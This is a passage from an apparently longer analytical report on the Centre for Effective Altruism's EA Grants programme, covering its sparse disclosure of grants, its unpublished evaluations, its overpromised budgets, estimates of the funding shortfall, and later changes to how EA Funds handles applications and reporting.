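|---|---|---|
| 2017 round | 21, all named | £369,924 |
| Referral round, 2018 | 7 of 22 described, 2 of them named | about $850,000 |
| Public round, autumn 2018 | none | none |
| 11 grants, 2019 and early 2020 | none | $199,862 |

In 2018 a reader asked for the full list of referral grants, with amounts. CEA replied that it had no full list yet and was still working out its approach. Its best guess was that "we'll want to share details of some, but not all of the grants", so the gaps were partly deliberate. There can be good reasons to keep a grant private, especially one that pays somebody's living costs, but CEA gave none in its answer. A year earlier it had named even the recipient of a £662 grant.

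In January 2020 a forum user writing as AnonymousEAForumAccount asked Ross for the unpublished total of the autumn round, so that readers could work out how much money other funders would need to replace. Her reply three weeks later discussed the anonymous donor and the growth of EA Funds but did not give the total. The same user later put the round at under $200,000. The user seems to have mistaken CEA's total for 2019 and early 2020 for the autumn total. CEA's figure covered Ross's 11 grants, which included urgent requests unrelated to the autumn round.

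CEA did not update the EA Grants website after the first round, so when the public round opened in September 2018, visitors still read that applications were closed. The site also kept inviting educational projects that CEA could not legally fund, even after a community member pointed out the error.

In November 2019, Ross wrote that she was preparing a write-up of the grants she had evaluated since joining, and that she would post it on the forum and CEA's blog and link to it from her own post. She never added the link, and CEA never published the write-up. The only decision from that year that she explained in detail was to refuse the EA Hotel a grant.

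### A payout report from the same year

EA Funds, which was still part of CEA in 2019, published far more about its grants. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund, covers $875,150 paid to 21 recipients, almost the same amount of money and number of grants as the referral round. It names every recipient and gives the amount, a one-sentence description and the reasons of the fund manager who most favoured the grant.

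Some of the reasons given are thin. The case for giving Shahar Avin $40,000 for research on AI strategy is a few lines long and rests on his past work and on recommendations from people the managers trusted. Oliver Habryka wrote much more, because he thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback. He praised Alex Turner for teaching himself the mathematics and seeking criticism early, but doubted that Turner's research on limiting an AI system's impact would solve the central problems. He would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of $30,000, without the support of other researchers. He was least sure of a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis for study before a doctorate, and said he had not had time to look closely at the reviews of Lummis's work.

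Readers can also see personal connections in the payout report. Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan and mentioned that they had founded a company together. Nobody outside CEA can check for such connections in the referral round, where they were more likely.

The managers had recommended two further grants, worth $48,000, that CEA did not pay. One was for work on preventing burnout. The request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA considered a revised version outside the fund's scope. The other would have paid for copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about rational thinking for winners of mathematics olympiads. Private donors funded both instead.

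A payout report explains why a fund made a grant, but not what the recipient achieved with it. By 2022 EA Funds had published no assessments of finished grants either. EA Grants was therefore not unusual in failing to publish results, though it was more secretive than most about its recipients.

### The promised evaluations

The reader who requested the referral list also asked whether CEA was evaluating the 2017 projects, whose leaders had received their money about a year earlier. CEA answered "Not at the moment" and said it would assign this to the evaluator it planned to hire.

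In its late-2018 fundraising appeal, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it would complete an impact review of EA Grants and Community Building Grants in the first half of 2019, and then raise money for the two programmes separately. On 21 May 2019 it added a note to the appeal saying that the review would be late, and that it would raise money that year for Community Building Grants but not for EA Grants. This was a strong hint that EA Grants might close, nearly six months before Ross publicly discussed closing it, but only someone rereading the old appeal would have seen it.

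CEA evaluated some grants internally, using the process Ross had set up, but never published the results. On its web page *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, CEA admits that it made no public assessment of the grants "despite publicly committing to doing so multiple times". It also thinks regular assessment would very likely have made the programme more effective. One reason CEA gives for closing EA Grants is that other grantmakers had better ways of learning from past grants.

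### The charge of overpromising

AnonymousEAForumAccount welcomed Ross's November 2019 post but disagreed with her claim that CEA had failed to explain the programme's role. The user said Ross's predecessors had clearly described the programme as a major funder but had then not provided the money.

The user cited the £2 million plan for 2018 and the late-2018 appeal, in which CEA said it had $3.7 million to grant through EA Grants and Community Building Grants, on top of a core budget of $5 million. CEA did not say how it would divide the $3.7 million between the two programmes. The user argued that such figures, together with repeated announcements that a public round was imminent, had probably led applicants and donors to overestimate the funding for early projects. The user had a "strong intuition" that this had contributed to a shortage.

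In 2022 the same user returned to the subject in a long critique of CEA's community-building work, written for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism. The critique contains better evidence that people were misled. In August 2018, a month before the four-week public round opened, CEA was still describing a relaunch with a £2 million budget and rolling applications. That spring Nick Beckstead, who was stepping down as manager of two of the EA Funds, had advised people with small projects to try EA Grants because it would have more time to vet them, although it was still closed to the public. Outsiders had little reason to doubt this advice, since Beckstead was a CEA trustee. He may have believed that the programme would reopen by June, as announced.

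The critique also mentions donors who saw a project's lack of an EA Grant as a sign that it was not worth funding, even though the people behind it might never have had a chance to apply. It doesn't establish how often this happened or how many projects failed for lack of money.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has since accepted much of the criticism. It acknowledges on its mistakes page that the missed opening dates of 2018 gave people a mistaken impression of whether the community needed other sources of funding. An earlier version mentioned only the date missed in February, and CEA corrected it after the critic pointed out the later announcements.

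### How large was the shortfall?

The 2022 critique estimates that in 2018 and 2019 CEA granted about $2 million of the roughly $6 million it had intended to grant. Both figures combine EA Grants and Community Building Grants, so the $4 million shortfall is for the two programs together.

The intended sum seems to combine the £2 million (about $2.6 million) planned for EA Grants in 2018 with the $3.7 million for both programmes in 2019. The $2 million granted is close to the total of three known amounts: $850,000 in referral grants, about $200,000 from EA Grants in 2019 and early 2020, and about $875,000 in Community Building Grants in 2019.

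This leaves out the first year of Community Building Grants. The programme awarded about $623,000 in spring 2018, and CEA capped the next round at $150,000, according to *EA Community Building Grants applications open*. The omission is fair because the $6 million does not include a 2018 target for these grants either.

The estimate also seems to omit the autumn round of EA Grants, which is a more serious problem. If the unexplained $539,000 of 2019 spending all went to people chosen in that round, the total granted would rise to nearly $2.5 million, or about 40% of the intended sum. A very generous count that also included the 2018 Community Building Grants, at their maximum, would come to about $3.2 million, only half of what CEA had said it would grant.

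The amount CEA intended to spend is less certain. In January 2020 CEA acknowledged that it had spent significantly less on the two programmes than the $3.7 million, but it described this as a shortfall in 2018. If the $3.7 million was for 2018, it probably included the £2 million, and the critic counted that money twice. CEA may simply have given the wrong year, since the appeal gave the figure alongside its budget for 2019. The £2 million also deserves less weight as a target, because it was a loose guess, whereas CEA presented the $3.7 million as an existing budget while asking for donations.

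CEA attributed the delays of 2018 to a lack of staff. A funder can have good reason to spend less than planned if too few applications are worth supporting, but CEA could not have known how many good projects the public would propose until it invited applications.

### Ross's and Dalton's replies

Ross accepted that CEA's statements had probably given people a false idea of how much money was available, and that the programme had promised too much and delivered too little. But she was not convinced that there had been a serious shortage of money, given the projects people had wanted to pursue in 2019. She thought feedback and support were scarcer than money because they take so much of a grantmaker's time, so she was enthusiastic about Charity Entrepreneurship's training programme.

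The Long-Term Future Fund's experience that spring is some evidence against Ross's view, at least for work on long-term risks. After an unexpected donation of about $715,000, EA Funds reopened applications for two weeks, and the managers liked enough projects to recommend grants worth more than the donation. Three organisations received $250,000 of the money eventually paid, and most of the rest went to individuals and small projects. Ross could still be right that many recipients would have gained more from good advice, and a fund with more to spend may also accept weaker applications.

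In 2022, the critic mainly asked CEA to publish its internal evaluations of EA Grants, or at least a summary. The critic wanted to know how many grants Ross had found exciting, promising, worrying or impossible to judge, how much money had gone to each group, how this varied by cause, and whether referral grants had turned out better or worse than the others.

Max Dalton, then CEA's executive director, replied that other grantmakers would learn little from the evaluations. He argued that the programme had obvious and serious problems and was too far from good practice to be a useful model. He said CEA had informed its board and the main grantmakers, who could ask questions, and that others had since run better experiments of the same kind. He added that a public version would take valuable staff time, and that a basic summary would take less time but be even less useful, especially as EA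 Grants had paid out nothing for about three years. CEA was also generally reluctant to publish evaluations, because many of the most important findings concern individuals or sensitive situations.

Dalton's argument is convincing about the administration, since few funders need a detailed report to learn that they should keep records and pay on time. Her argument is weaker about the grants, because people can still find out whether a researcher finished a paper or a new charity survived, even if CEA kept poor records. CEA had been willing to fund projects mainly for what others could learn from them, but people can't learn much from projects they have never heard of. CEA could also have published a count of the grants in each of Ross's four groups without revealing anything about any individual. This should not have taken long, since she had already sorted them.

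Dalton and the critic also disagreed about how CEA should respond to the broken promises. CEA had stopped sharing specific budgets and timetables by default until it was reasonably confident of meeting them. The critic objected that withholding them made it just as hard for others to plan, and suggested giving wide ranges and updating them promptly. Dalton answered that CEA still announced its plans soon after making them, and that anyone worried about duplicating its work could ask.

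### Rolling applications at EA Funds

EA Funds eventually introduced the rolling applications that CEA had planned for EA Grants. In 2019 its funds already described applications as rolling, but they still made decisions in batches. According to *EA Meta Fund and Long Term Future Fund are looking for* (2019), a call for applications, anyone who missed the 11 October deadline would usually wait about four months for an answer.

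By December 2020 EA Funds reported directly to the board instead of to CEA's executive director, though it stayed in the same legal entity and CEA still provided operational support. EA Funds later abolished rounds for the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. It aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42, and urgent cases could take only a few days. The minimum grant, which had been $10,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, fell to $1,000.

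The new system did not guarantee the same openness as the 2019 payout reports. Recipients could now ask for anonymous grants with no public report. In 2022 both funds published payout reports later than they had promised, and one manager blamed the growing number of grants.

EA Funds was separate from CEA for less than five years. The two merged on 1 July 2025 (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026), and EA Funds stopped making grants from 1 June to 31 July that year. After the pause, EA Funds announced on its website, in *Evaluation Process Update*, that it would prioritise registered American and British charities among applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund. Individuals, for whom CEA had created EA Grants, could still apply, but they again had lower priority and had to allow extra time.

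Grants to individuals remained difficult for CEA to administer. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead wrote in 2026 that unusual grants, including some to individuals, had taken a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for CEA. These problems had gradually limited which grants the lead was willing to consider. The outgoing managers still wanted people with early projects to be able to apply for funding at any time without an introduction, and they expected the new Transformative AI Fund to make this possible.

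That fund accepts applications all year and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It has no published target for response times because EA Funds would not give numbers "before we can stand behind them". EA Funds warned that the first few months would be slower. It promised quarterly public reports with totals by cause and size, an assessment of impact, and explanations of a representative selection of grants. Recipients who need privacy will appear only in the totals. The first report is due before the end of 2026.
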